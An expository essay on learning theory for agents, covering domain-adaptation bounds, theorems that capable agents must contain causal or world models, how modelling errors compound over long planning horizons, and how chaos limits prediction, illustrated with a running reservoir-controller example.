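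Ben-David's bound holds both before and after the change of features. Before the change, λ was 0, but D was 1 for a class of intervals because the inputs of the two domains didn't overlap. Afterwards, D was 0 and λ was 1. The bound for a classifier with no source error is 1 in both cases, but the change moved all of the uncertainty from D, which the learner could estimate, to λ, which it couldn't.

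Leaving the features unchanged would not have guaranteed success either. A learner that saw only the source examples could have chosen the hypothesis that predicts 1 everywhere above −½, which fits the source perfectly but gets half of the target wrong. A λ of zero means that a good hypothesis exists, but it doesn't help the learner find it.

Matching feature distributions also causes errors when outcomes are more common in one domain than in the other. Suppose floods occur on 10 per cent of days in the source valley and 50 per cent in the target valley. If the features have the same distribution in both valleys, any classifier using them predicts floods equally often in both. The differences between its predicted rate and the two true rates then add up to at least 40 percentage points, so its error rates in the two valleys add up to at least 40 per cent. Zhao and colleagues prove a more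 general but looser bound, which also covers features that match only approximately and gives a minimum total error of about 7 per cent here.

They also trained networks to recognise digits in one set of images (the source) and adapt to another (the target) with different proportions of each digit. In four tasks, accuracy on the target images rose for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the source images kept improving. This fits the theory, although these results alone don't show that the difference in proportions caused the decline.

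### Learning from many domains

Data from several source domains might reveal which rules hold everywhere. In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) ask how much such data can reveal without any assumption about how the sources and the target domain are related. Their motivating case is a diagnostic tool that large research hospitals develop for rural populations that have no data of their own.

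They point out that no absolute guarantee is possible. If all the hospitals have identical populations and the rural population is very different, data from a hundred hospitals are no better than data from one. They set a relative goal instead. They rule out any hypothesis whose error at any hospital exceeds a threshold β. The source data provide no basis for choosing among the remaining hypotheses, so the goal is for the learner to do about as well on the target as the worst of them. In Zhao's example with its original inputs, the intervals that fit the source perfectly have target errors of up to one half, so this goal requires little more than guessing.

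Even this modest goal can require a lot of data. Dwork and colleagues assume that at least one hypothesis has an error of no more than α, which is below β, at all k hospitals. In the worst case, the number of labelled patients that the learner needs is, up to constant and logarithmic factors,

k · (d + ln(1/δ)) · β / (β − α)²,

where δ is the acceptable chance of failure and d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. The VC dimension measures the richness of a hypothesis class as the largest number of inputs that its hypotheses can label in every possible way. With 50 hospitals, a VC dimension of 40, error levels of 5 and 10 per cent and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the formula gives about 86,000 patients.

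The number of patients needed grows with the number of hospitals, k, because different bad rules may fail at different hospitals. In the hard case that Dwork and colleagues construct, one rule works everywhere, and each of the many others has slightly too much error at exactly one hospital. In the target population, the first rule is always right and every other rule is wrong half the time. To find the good rule, the learner has to collect data on enough patients at every hospital to detect the rules that fail there.

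The requirement falls if the learner only has to match the worst hypothesis that passes at all but a fraction γ of the hospitals. The formula then uses 1/γ in place of k, so with γ at 10 per cent, the figure of 86,000 drops to about 17,000. This benchmark is weaker, because the larger set of passing hypotheses may include one that does worse on the target.

Dwork and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, adding a small number of labelled target examples does not reduce the amount of source data required. The requirement persists until the learner has about (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² target examples, where ε is the extra error allowed. For an ε of 10 per cent, that is around 4,300 in the example above, again up to a constant factor. With that many, the learner could ignore the hospitals and learn from the target alone. If some surviving hypothesis makes no errors on the target, the threshold is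 lower, at about 430.

This result covers the worst case, and a few target labels can be very valuable in easier cases. Mehra's example has only two possible versions of the target, which disagree about every point, so one label is enough to tell them apart. Redko and colleagues describe an analysis, also by Ben-David's group, of how best to combine source and target examples when D and λ are small. If D and λ add up to 0.1 and the VC dimension is 40, source data help until the learner has about 4,000 labelled target examples. Beyond that, including source data does more harm than good. Dwork and colleagues don't assume that the domains are similar in this way, so they can't guarantee the same benefit.

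### What assumptions can guarantee

Redko and colleagues describe theorems showing that adaptation can be impossible even with huge amounts of data from both the source and target domains. Any guarantee therefore has to come from assumptions about how the two domains are related. Two of the most useful are that inputs relate to outcomes in the same way in both domains, and that the source data cover the situations that occur in the target.

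Together, these give a simple guarantee. Suppose the law is the same in both domains, and no situation is more than w times as common in the target as in the source. Each kind of mistake is then at most w times as common in the target, so

target error ≤ w · source error.

With a source error of 2 per cent and a w of 5, the target error is at most 10 per cent. If more source data reduce the source error, this bound falls in proportion, so the agent's uncertainty about the target is sample-reducible. Redko and colleagues report a related bound that uses an average of the ratio between the two domains instead of its maximum.

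Combining several sources can also provide coverage. Suppose the target is a mixture of source domains, and each source has a predictor with an error of at most ε on its own domain. Averaging the predictors with fixed weights can give an error of one half, even if each is perfect on its own domain, because the average includes each predictor's output on inputs absent from its training data. But if each predictor's weight depends on how probable the current input is in that predictor's domain, the error on the mixture is at most ε.

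Without coverage, w is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds. A stable law then helps only if the agent knows enough about the law's form to extrapolate. If the rainfall controller's hypothesis class contained both the true curve and one that matched it up to 90 millimetres and then flattened out, the controller could not determine from records of lighter rain which curve to use in a heavier storm.

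When the law linking inputs to outcomes changes, past data that covers the inputs is not enough to guarantee accurate predictions. Zhao and colleagues prove an upper bound on target error whose last term is the rate at which the source and target laws disagree. If the input distributions are identical and the laws disagree on 5 per cent of days, the target error is at most 5 percentage points above the source error. This term is zero if the law is stable, but it could be large after a wildfire.

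Causal questions need the same two assumptions. Suppose the controller installs a snow gauge, and snowmelt turns out to be the only thing that affects both streams. Snow melts on half of all days. The east stream runs high on 80 per cent of those days and 20 per cent of the others, while the west stream runs high exactly when snow melts. The west stream therefore runs high on 80 per cent of the days when the east stream does. To predict the effect of pumping, the controller instead splits the days when the east stream runs high into those with snowmelt, when the west stream is always high, and those without, when it never is. It then averages the two rates, weighting them by how often snow melts across all days. This gives the correct answer of one half without a trial.

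The calculation works only if the pump leaves the rule for the west stream unchanged and the records include days when the east stream ran high but no snow melted. If the gauge showed that snow melted on exactly the days when both streams ran high, there would be no such days, and the range would again be 0.5 to 1.

An agent can partly check coverage by comparing old inputs with new ones, even without outcomes from the new conditions. That comparison can't show whether the law has changed. After the wildfire, the rain gauges would give ordinary readings, so to detect the change the controller would need river measurements or knowledge of what fire does to soil.

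## Does greater capability require a more complete model?

An agent's past data may not determine what will happen after a change. If an agent nevertheless does well after every change, or achieves any goal it receives, its choices must reflect knowledge of how its world works. Several theorems published since 2024 specify how much it must know.

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the "good regulator theorem", which people often cite as proof that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. Richens and Everitt point out in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024) that the theorem shows only that some best controller responds to each state of the system in a fixed way. That response could be the same in every state, such as keeping a valve half open. Rodney Brooks, by contrast, argued in 1991 that an agent can do without a model because the world is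 its own best model, so the agent can look instead of predicting.

### Adapting to every change

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes a single decision to maximise utility. Its environment is a network of variables, some of which cause others, and a distribution shift is an intervention on this network. A *local* intervention changes a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on the others, for example by fixing its value or reversing it. A mixture is one of several local interventions, chosen at random with stated probabilities. The agent knows which shift has occurred but can't retrain. Adapting to an unannounced shift is at least as hard, so it requires at least as much knowledge.

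Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent makes the best decision under every mixture of local interventions, its decisions determine the causal model of everything that affects its utility, including variables it can't observe. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains the intuition. To control its utility whatever changes, the agent must know how utility depends on its direct causes, how those depend on their own causes, and so on upstream.

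The proof looks for mixtures at which the agent's best decision changes. Suppose the reservoir controller issues flood warnings and scores 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong. It should warn whenever the chance of a flood is above one half. An observer wants to find p, the probability of a flood when snow melts. The observer tells the controller that, with probability q, someone will flood the river deliberately, and otherwise the snow will melt. The chance of a flood is then

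q + (1 − q) · p.

If p is 0.3, this passes one half when q passes 2/7, or about 0.29. The observer can raise q until the controller starts to warn, then calculate p from that value of q. Repeating the procedure with the snow kept frozen gives the probability of a flood without snowmelt. If the two probabilities differ, snowmelt affects flooding.

A controller with a little regret may switch too early or too late. If it can lose up to 0.02 points per decision, it might switch anywhere between a flood chance of 0.49 and 0.51, so the observer's estimate of p could be wrong by about 0.014. Doubling the regret roughly doubles this error. Richens and Everitt prove that the error generally grows in proportion to regret when regret is small, and that some causal links may be too weak to detect given this error. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to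 find low-regret decisions under these shifts.

The theorem assumes that the best decision depends on the state of the environment and that the agent's decision doesn't affect its utility by changing the environment. Issuing a flood warning meets the second condition, but opening a gate doesn't. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions do change their environment. The theorem also has rare exceptions. For example, a variable that affects how widely an outcome varies but not its average may never change the best decision.

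### Reading a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues instead ask what an agent must know to achieve many goals in one unchanging environment. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as raising the lake, emptying the spillway and raising the lake again, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is the agent's failure rate. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities and a way to get from any state to any other, and that the agent observes the state completely.

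The proof gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose closing a gate raises the lake with probability 0.9. The agent must close the gate ten times and bet, through its first action, on whether the lake will rise at most k times or more than k times. When k is 8, "more than 8" is the better bet, with a 74 per cent chance. When k is 9, "at most 9" is better, with a 65 per cent chance. A good agent therefore switches from "more than k" to "at most k" between 8 and 9, so an observer can infer that the probability is near 0.9. If the probability were 0.7, the agent would switch between 6 and 7.

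Repeating this for every transition recovers the whole transition function. If P is the true probability of a transition, the theorem guarantees that

error ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For a P of 0.9 and a failure rate of 10 per cent, the error is at most 0.14 at a depth of 11 and 0.014 at a depth of 1,001. Goals about a hundred times deeper therefore require a model ten times as accurate. Depth can also make up for a high failure rate. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as an optimal agent still has an error of at most 0.042 at a depth of 1,001.

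The bound allows large *relative* errors about rare events. Suppose closing the gate jams it one time in 1,000. At a depth of 1,001 and a failure rate of 10 per cent, the bound is about 0.0015, so the agent could treat a jam as impossible and still meet the standard.

At a depth of 1, the formula divides by zero and gives no bound. Richens and colleagues prove that no bound on any transition probability can be derived from the choices of a myopic agent, which cares only about the state immediately after its next action, even if those choices are perfect. If a perfect myopic controller closes the gate to raise the lake, its choice shows only that closing the gate works at least as well as opening it. The chances of success could be 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.002 and 0.001. Deeper goals reveal more because the agent has to bet on how often something will happen over many attempts.

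Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of the agents. The average error of the recovered models still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent's average regret stayed low.

The two theorems cover different tasks, and Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in the same one. In the earlier example of two streams that always run high together, the transition function can be the same whether one stream feeds the other or snow feeds both. An agent could then achieve every goal in that environment with the wrong causal model, and the mistake would matter only if someone intervened on one stream.

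They also caution that their theorem doesn't show how an agent uses its knowledge. An observer can calculate a world model from the agent's choices, but the agent may not plan with one.

### Random choices and hidden states

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent never randomises. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption. The error bound still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but it is looser. For the gate example at a depth of 1,001, it rises from 0.014 to about 0.020. The failure rate must also be below one half, because an agent that picks between the two bets by coin toss succeeds at least half as often as an optimal agent, yet its choices reveal nothing.

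For agents that don't randomise, Cifuentes also uses simpler goals to make the error shrink faster as depth increases. "At most 9 rises in 10 attempts" covers 1,023 different sequences of outcomes, whereas Cifuentes's goals offer only two, such as r rises in a row or s failures in a row. If a rise has probability 0.9, a perfect agent prefers 21 rises in a row (probability 0.109) to one failure (0.1), but prefers one failure to 22 rises in a row (0.098). Those two choices show that the probability of a rise is between about 0.897 and 0.901. For a fixed failure rate below one half, the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n. At a depth of 1,000, log n / n is about 0.007 and 1/√n is about 0.03, though the constants in the two bounds differ.

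Cifuentes also proves that the result for randomising agents holds when the agent can't fully observe the state and, surprisingly, even when every state looks the same to it. The result holds because the goals still refer to the true states and have no deadline. An agent that wanders at random will eventually make all the required attempts, so its only real decision is the initial bet, and to bet well it must know the true probability.

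This shows that an agent can't meet the standard without knowing about states it can't distinguish, but not that it can learn about them. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to observations instead, and all states looked the same, an agent could be perfect without knowing any transition probabilities.

### Competence on average

Real agents are usually good at most tasks and bad at some. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, therefore assumes only that an agent's regret is low on average over a stated distribution of tasks, and allows the agent to randomise.

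Each task comes down to a bet on whether some event will happen. Let w be the probability that the agent picks the worse side, and let m be the distance between the event's probability and one half. Nayebi measures regret as the fraction of the best possible success rate that the agent loses, which is

regret = w · 4m / (1 + 2m).

For an event with an 80 per cent chance, m is 0.3 and regret is 0.75w, so an agent with a regret of 0.03 can pick the wrong side only 4 per cent of the time. For an event with a 51 per cent chance, even an agent that always picks the wrong side has a regret of only 0.04. An agent with low regret must therefore know which events are clearly likely or unlikely, but it may know little about events with a chance close to 50 per cent.

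When the agent observes the state completely, Nayebi uses bets like those of Richens and colleagues to recover the transition function. If the average regret is 0.015 over bets on 10,000 attempts, the average error is at most about 0.04. Half of that bound comes from the regret, so bets covering more attempts would not remove it. Even a small average error can include serious mistakes. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities, and the average error would be 0.04 if 80 of them were completely wrong and the rest were exact.

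When states are hidden, Nayebi's bets concern what the agent will observe after a given series of actions. Perfect bets at even odds still don't reveal an event's probability, because an agent bets the same way on a 60 per cent chance as on a 90 per cent chance. To find the probability, Nayebi has the agent choose between betting on the event and entering lotteries with different known chances of winning. With ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.001, the typical error in the estimated probability is at most about 0.07.

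Low regret can also require memory. Suppose that, for the same rainfall reading today, the chance of a flood is 80 per cent after a wet week and 20 per cent after a dry one. If both kinds of week are equally common, a controller that remembers only today's reading will bet correctly half the time, while one that remembers the week can be right 80 per cent of the time. Nayebi proves that an agent with low enough regret can't treat two histories alike when opposite bets are clearly favoured after each. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) also focuses on what an agent retains from its history rather than how it maps tasks to actions.

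These conclusions depend on the tasks. If no bet turns on whether last week was wet, the controller can forget it without any regret.

### Certifying a model in pieces

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that no realistic agent is competent at everything. They prove that if a policy is suboptimal, never randomises and depends only on the current state and goal, then for any failure rate below 100 per cent, the policy will fail more often than that at some sufficiently deep goal. Small shortfalls can compound. If an agent's chance of achieving a sub-goal is 99 per cent of the best possible, its chance of achieving it in all of 500 independent repetitions is less than 1 per cent of the best possible.

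They therefore assess one transition at a time. They construct goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition's probability, and check how the agent bets. If the transition passes, or is "certified", and δ is below one half, the error in the estimate recovered from the agent's choices is at most

1 / [2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

For the gate example, with a failure rate of 10 per cent, this gives a bound of 0.063 at a depth of 11, less than half the 0.14 that Richens and colleagues guarantee. But the second term doesn't shrink with depth. At a depth of 1,001, this bound is 0.012 and the older one is 0.014, and by 2,001 the older one is tighter.

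An agent can do some tasks well even if its model is too poor for others. Lu and colleagues tested agents that used incomplete models to plan routes through a 625-cell maze. When a key and a door were placed at certified transitions, the agents reached both by nearly the best route. When a pen and paper were placed at transitions that had failed certification, the agents moved erratically and often got stuck in loops.

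However, the certification procedure needs the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it. It accepts a transition only if the agent's choices are consistent with that probability, so certified transitions were bound to have smaller errors. An auditor could use the procedure to check an agent against a simulator or good records, but not to find out whether the agent is right about something the auditor doesn't know.

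Lu and colleagues also prove that when an agent does badly at a set of goals, someone can construct a false model of the world under which the same behaviour would look competent. An observer who sees only the behaviour therefore can't tell whether the agent has a wrong model or plans badly with a correct one.

### What a capable agent can still get wrong

Each of these theorems shows that an agent must know certain things to be competent at a certain set of tasks. This supports the view that greater capability tends to require a more complete model. If an agent has to handle more kinds of change and pursue longer goals, its model can be wrong about fewer things without hurting its performance.

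The same theorems also imply limits on capability. If some part of how the world works can't be learned from the available data, no training method can guarantee competence at tasks that depend on it. Richens and Everitt apply this to a classifier trained only on how often features and labels occur together. To adapt to every local shift in the features or labels, it must have learned whether the labels cause the features or vice versa, which generally can't be determined from such data alone. Richens and colleagues similarly conclude that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world, so they expect reliable long-term planning only where such a model is feasible to learn.

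An agent can be extremely capable without a complete model. Suppose two worlds have the same 1,000 transitions but differ in the probabilities of 900 of them, and an agent's tasks involve only the other 100. Any policy that stays within those 100 does equally well in both worlds. The agent could perform its tasks as well as possible while mistaking one world for the other, and its success would not be evidence of the mistake.

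Improving at existing tasks can make an agent's model more accurate about the parts of the world those tasks involve, but the model needs to cover more of the world only if a new task depends on something it leaves out. The reservoir controller can handle any number of mild winters perfectly without a model of snow. The network that predicted orbits accurately without Newton's law also had no training task that required it to calculate forces.

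Sometimes a partial model is preferable. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, study models limited to the states and actions that help achieve a user's intentions. They prove that agents able to achieve a general range of intentions expressed in language must have such partial models. In tabletop robotics tasks, agents using partial models had fewer options to search and earned higher rewards than agents using full world models. Completeness is a disadvantage when an agent must search through everything it knows, which is a separate problem from the limited memory of an embedded agent.

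### How far the theorems apply to the open world

The theorem for multi-step goals assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out irreversible events. A controller can't repeatedly test what makes a dam collapse, because it can't undo the collapse. The theorem also assumes fixed transition probabilities, but a wildfire or a new upstream dam would change them.

The causal theorem's requirements are even harder to meet. A binary variable has four local interventions: leave it alone, set it to 0, set it to 1, or reverse it. Ten such variables allow about a million combinations, not counting mixtures of them. Nobody could test an agent on all of these in a real river valley. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that is competent across fewer shifts would still need some causal knowledge, though less than a complete model. They also acknowledge that some shifts,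 such as the appearance of new variables, don't fit naturally into their framework.

Average-case results like Nayebi's are easier to apply, because an evaluator can estimate average regret from a sample of tasks. The conclusion then holds for the distribution the sample came from. If the agent later faces tasks from a different distribution, its past performance doesn't guarantee that the conclusion still holds.

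A real agent can also relearn after a change, whereas these theorems concern what it must know beforehand. A controller that knows nothing about snow could handle its first snowmelt flood badly and its tenth well. Richens and colleagues accept that agents will need some such learning wherever they can't learn a good model in advance, and note that how fast they can interact with the environment limits this learning. Relearning works only when the agent can survive its mistakes, so it wouldn't help if the first flood destroyed the dam.

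All the recovery methods also start from a list of states, variables or observations that the researchers supply. In a simulated maze, the list is complete by design. In the reservoir's valley, an evaluator who hadn't thought of snow would not set any goals or shifts involving it. The controller could then pass every test even if its model, like the evaluator's, left out snow.

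## How do small errors grow over long operation?

An agent's model can cover everything relevant and still contain small errors. Over years of operation, these errors may stay harmless or grow until the model is useless. Which happens depends on whether the errors cancel, whether later predictions build on earlier ones, and whether the system itself amplifies small differences.

### Bias and noise

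The reservoir controller's inflow gauge reads 0.1 cubic metres a second too high, which amounts to 8,640 cubic metres a day. Suppose the controller keeps a running total of the water in the lake by adding each day's measured inflow and subtracting what it releases. After n days, the total is 8,640n cubic metres too high.

The total also contains random errors from evaporation and from small streams that bypass the gauge. Suppose these errors are independent from day to day, average out to zero and have a standard deviation of 100,000 cubic metres, more than eleven times the daily bias. The variances of independent errors add up, so after n days the standard deviation is 100,000√n. The bias catches up when

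8,640n = 100,000√n,

which happens after about 134 days. After ten years, the bias has added 31.5 million cubic metres, and the random errors have a standard deviation of only 6 million.

A single independent reading of the lake's level removes both accumulated errors. If the lake covers 10 square kilometres, a reading accurate to within a centimetre gives its volume to within 100,000 cubic metres, however long the controller's running total has been drifting. The errors then start to grow again, but with a reading every 30 days, the accumulated bias never exceeds 260,000 cubic metres.

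The level reading also helps to measure the bias. Over one year, the random errors amount to about 0.06 cubic metres a second, so the gap between the running total and the reading gives the bias to within roughly that much. Over ten years, the uncertainty falls to 0.02. However, the gap doesn't show where the error comes from, because water seeping out through the lake bed at 0.1 cubic metres a second would produce the same gap.

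### Planning with a slightly wrong model

When an agent plans, it predicts the next state, then uses that prediction to predict the state after it. The simulation lemma is the standard result on how much error this can cause. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) traces the lemma to a 2002 paper by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh.

Suppose an agent starts from a known state and earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each of H steps. Suppose also that, for every state and action, its model's probabilities for the next state are within e of the true ones in total variation distance. The lemma bounds the error in the model's prediction of a policy's total reward.

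To prove it, start with the true world and replace its transitions with the model's, one step at a time. Replacing the transition after step t changes the probability of any later event by at most e. There are H − t steps left, each worth at most 1, so the expected total changes by at most e(H − t). Adding these changes together gives

value error ≤ e[(H − 1) + (H − 2) + … + 1] = eH(H − 1)/2.

If e is 0.001, the error is at most about 5 out of a possible 100 over 100 steps, and about 500 out of 1,000 over 1,000 steps. A plan ten times as long has a bound a hundred times as large, because there are ten times as many errors and each can spoil about ten times as many later steps. An agent that chooses the plan that looks best in its model can lose up to twice the bound, since it may overrate the plan it picks and underrate the best one. According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*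 (2022), this quadratic growth is why some researchers simulated fewer than ten steps at a time.

The bound becomes loose over long horizons. For 10,000 steps it gives about 50,000, although the total reward can't exceed 10,000. Lobel and Parr explain that the usual proof lets the model misplace a fresh e of probability at every step, even after it has misplaced nearly all of it. They instead track the overlap, the amount of probability that the model and the truth assign to the same states. At least a fraction 1 − e of the overlap survives each step, which leads to

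value error ≤ H − [1 − (1 − e)^H]/e.

For the same e, the bound is 4.8 out of 100, 368 out of 1,000 and about 9,000 out of 10,000. No smaller bound is possible without further assumptions. Suppose a pump never fails and earns a reward of 1 at every step, but the model gives it a 0.001 chance per step of breaking permanently. Over 1,000 steps, the model predicts a total reward of 632 when the true total is 1,000, so its error equals the bound of 368.

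In many environments, errors accumulate more slowly than this. If the effects of any wrong transition disappear within ten steps, each error adds at most 10e, so the total error over 1,000 steps is at most 10. The lemma doesn't give this smaller bound because it makes no assumptions about how the environment recovers from errors.

It also requires the model to be accurate in every state the plan might reach, but a learner can only check this on the data it has. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* describes a second version that starts from the average error on those data and adds a term for how far the plan departs from the policy that collected them.

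An agent could predict a plan's score directly, without simulating the steps. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) considers plans that receive a single score between 0 and 1 at the end. If an agent simulates a plan of H steps with an error of at most e per step and then scores the result, its prediction error is at most He, capped at 1, plus any error in the scoring. A model that predicts the score directly leads to a loss of at most twice its error, with no factor of H. But a long plan's score may be harder to predict, in which case the length still matters.

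### Drift in learned world models

These bounds describe the worst case, so researchers also measure how quickly errors grow in learned models. In *SmallWorlds*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2025) made the task as easy as they could by simulating objects that roll, spin and collide without any randomness, and by giving the models every quantity needed to predict the next state. They gave four types of network 10 true steps and had each predict the next 90.

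MoSim, a network that learns equations of motion, predicted the motion of a rotating body with a mean squared error of about 0.0000001. The error was 0.08 for the recurrent network used in DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning system. But Li and colleagues found that MoSim's error grew exponentially with the length of the prediction. They think this is because MoSim computes each state only from the previous one, which leaves little chance to correct errors. The other networks' errors depended less on length. In a task with a spinning object, errors fell over time, probably because the object came to rest.

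*PAN* (2025), which introduces a world model that generates video, similarly reports that every model tested became less consistent over time and that good single steps didn't guarantee stability. Two of the systems used the same underlying video generator but behaved in opposite ways over long sequences. *LongForcing* (2026) finds that generated video drifts in a consistent direction, so averaging many predictions would not remove the drift. It also points out that training on short sequences can't penalise failures that appear only in longer ones.

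Longer simulations can be useful, even though they include more of the model's errors, because they also show more of an action's consequences. *DRILL* (2026) trains robot policies on simulated sequences of different lengths and tests them on a benchmark of long manipulation tasks. One existing method's score fell from 67.4 with 20-step sequences to 49.8 with 200-step ones. The better of two DRILL versions rose from 74.4 at 20 steps to 83.4 at 100, then fell to 78.6 at 200. DRILL predicted progress on the task better than the existing method did, though it predicted individual pixels less accurately.

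Some long-range failures come from missing physics rather than from small errors that compound. Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026), in *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, tested a DreamerV3 model of a simulated two-legged walker at 13 levels of friction. As friction fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the trained walker's reward fell from about 650 to 200. They also measured how far the walker's motion departed from constant velocity over 64 steps, or about 1.6 seconds. This departure changed with friction in the physics simulator but stayed flat in the model's predictions.

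The model received only five observations before each prediction. These covered less than one stride and may not have shown how slippery the surface was. Schäfer and colleagues tested only one body and one type of model. When they trained a policy on 64-step predictions instead of the usual 15, its reward was about 400, compared with 955, although they don't claim the missing physics caused this.

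*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that several remedies reduce compounding errors but none eliminates them. One useful remedy is to return regularly to observed evidence, as the controller does when it reads the lake's level. The remedies are hard to compare because, as the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) notes, researchers have no standard way to measure drift.

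### Chaos and the prediction horizon

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially even if the agent's model is perfect. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works this out for a ball bouncing between three round disks. Suppose the ball's path is off by a small distance d. It hits a disk of radius R at a point where the surface faces at least d/R radians away from the expected direction. Reflection doubles this angle, so by the time the ball has travelled a distance L to the next disk, its path is off by at least

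2Ld/R.

When a ball bounces between disks of radius 2 centimetres placed 5 centimetres apart, each bounce multiplies the error in its predicted position by at least 5. An error the size of an atom, 10^−10 metres, grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, so the ball could miss the next disk. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from predicting much better, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain.

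If the largest acceptable error is D, the number of bounces an agent can predict is at most

N = ln(D/d) / ln 5.

An agent that knows the ball's position to within a millimetre can predict about two bounces before its error exceeds the acceptable limit, D, of 2 centimetres. Because the error grows fivefold with each bounce, measuring the position a million times more precisely adds ln(1,000,000)/ln 5, or about nine more bounces. For chaotic systems in general, the prediction horizon is the Lyapunov time, in which an error grows by a factor of about 2.7, multiplied by ln(D/d), where d is the initial error.

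The benefit of precision therefore depends on how errors grow. Suppose an agent makes its initial or per-step error a hundred times smaller and wants to know how much later the accumulated error will reach a fixed limit:

| Source of error | Growth over time t | Gain from errors 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | √t | 10,000 times as long |
| Constant bias | t | 100 times as long |
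| Planning with a wrong model, worst case | t² at first | 10 times as long |
| Chaos, in pinball | 5^t, with t in bounces | about 3 more bounces |

A learned model usually fails before chaos makes prediction impossible. *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (2026) tests networks on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard example of chaos. With the same number of adjustable parameters, a change in training let the networks predict for 6.97 units of time instead of 3.87 before the error passed a set limit, so the original training method, not the equation, had caused the earlier failure.

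Some systems may have a limit on how far ahead they can be forecast that better measurement cannot extend. Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* contrasts two works by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. In his 1963 model, a forecast can reach any length if the initial error is small enough. In 1969 he proposed that this is not true of some fluids with motion on many scales. Suppose errors take eight days to spread from storms to continents, four from clouds to storms, two from gusts to clouds, and half as long again at each smaller scale. An error would then reach the continents within 16 days, however small the scale at which it started.

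Weather simulations suggest that forecasts have a limit of about two weeks. Selz and Craig write in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* that tiny disturbances in such simulations affect even planetary-scale weather after about that time. Eos' *AI Meets Its Match* reports that AI weather models failed to reproduce this effect in an earlier study by the same researchers. Forecasts run on such a model from slightly different starting points would stay too close together, so a user could trust them for too long.

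### Does an unpredictable world limit a capable agent?

Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts, that chaos limits even an agent with unbounded cognitive ability. The agent would still have to measure the system, and because errors grow exponentially, how far ahead it can predict grows only logarithmically with the precision of its measurements. It could often predict a chaotic system's statistics, as people do for weather using climate records, but in some systems the statistics also change unpredictably. Heninger adds that an agent can't plan a consistently good strategy if it can't predict what will happen.

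Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* reject this last step. Heninger notes that professional players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at ramps, away from the disks where its motion is chaotic. The 12-bounce limit is therefore a poor guide to how many points a player can score. One commenter imagines a choice between an action that leads into chaos and another that earns the maximum reward. The best agent always takes the second, without needing to predict what would happen after the first.

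They also reply that fast feedback can replace long forecasts. Fusion reactors contain turbulent plasma by correcting its motion before it escapes. A rapidly vibrating pivot keeps Kapitza's pendulum balanced upside down without any prediction.

In control theory, the rate at which errors grow determines how much information a controller needs to contain them. If an error grows fivefold at each step, the controller must learn at each step which fifth of the possible range the system is in, which takes log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits. *Network entropy and data rates required for networked control* (2014) gives the general rule for linear systems, which is that the minimum number of bits per step is the sum of log₂ of the growth factors over all directions in which errors grow. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) describes extensions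 to noisy and nonlinear systems, and *Control of chaos with minimal information transfer* (2020) proves a version for keeping a chaotic system near a chosen set of states.

An agent would need to know the initial state with 232 extra bits of precision to predict 100 such steps from the start, which is physically impossible. A controller steering the system through those steps also needs 232 bits in total, but it can collect them a few at a time.

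To control a chaotic system, an agent must keep collecting observations. One commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* points out that a controller can no longer steer a chaotic system after losing contact with it. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) adds that the corrections must be of the same kind as the disturbances that chaos amplifies, and must arrive in less than the Lyapunov time. It is not known whether the brain amplifies atomic noise enough to affect behaviour, but if it does, controlling a person completely would require atomic-scale corrections inside the brain.

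Feedback also fails when the agent can't act quickly enough. Suppose a storm will bring 30 million cubic metres of water, and the reservoir controller can lower the lake by 5 million a day. It needs six days' warning to make room, which a weather forecast might provide. If it can lower the lake by only 2 million a day, it needs 15 days' warning. Even a very intelligent controller couldn't forecast the storm reliably that far ahead, so it would need bigger gates or a permanently lower lake.

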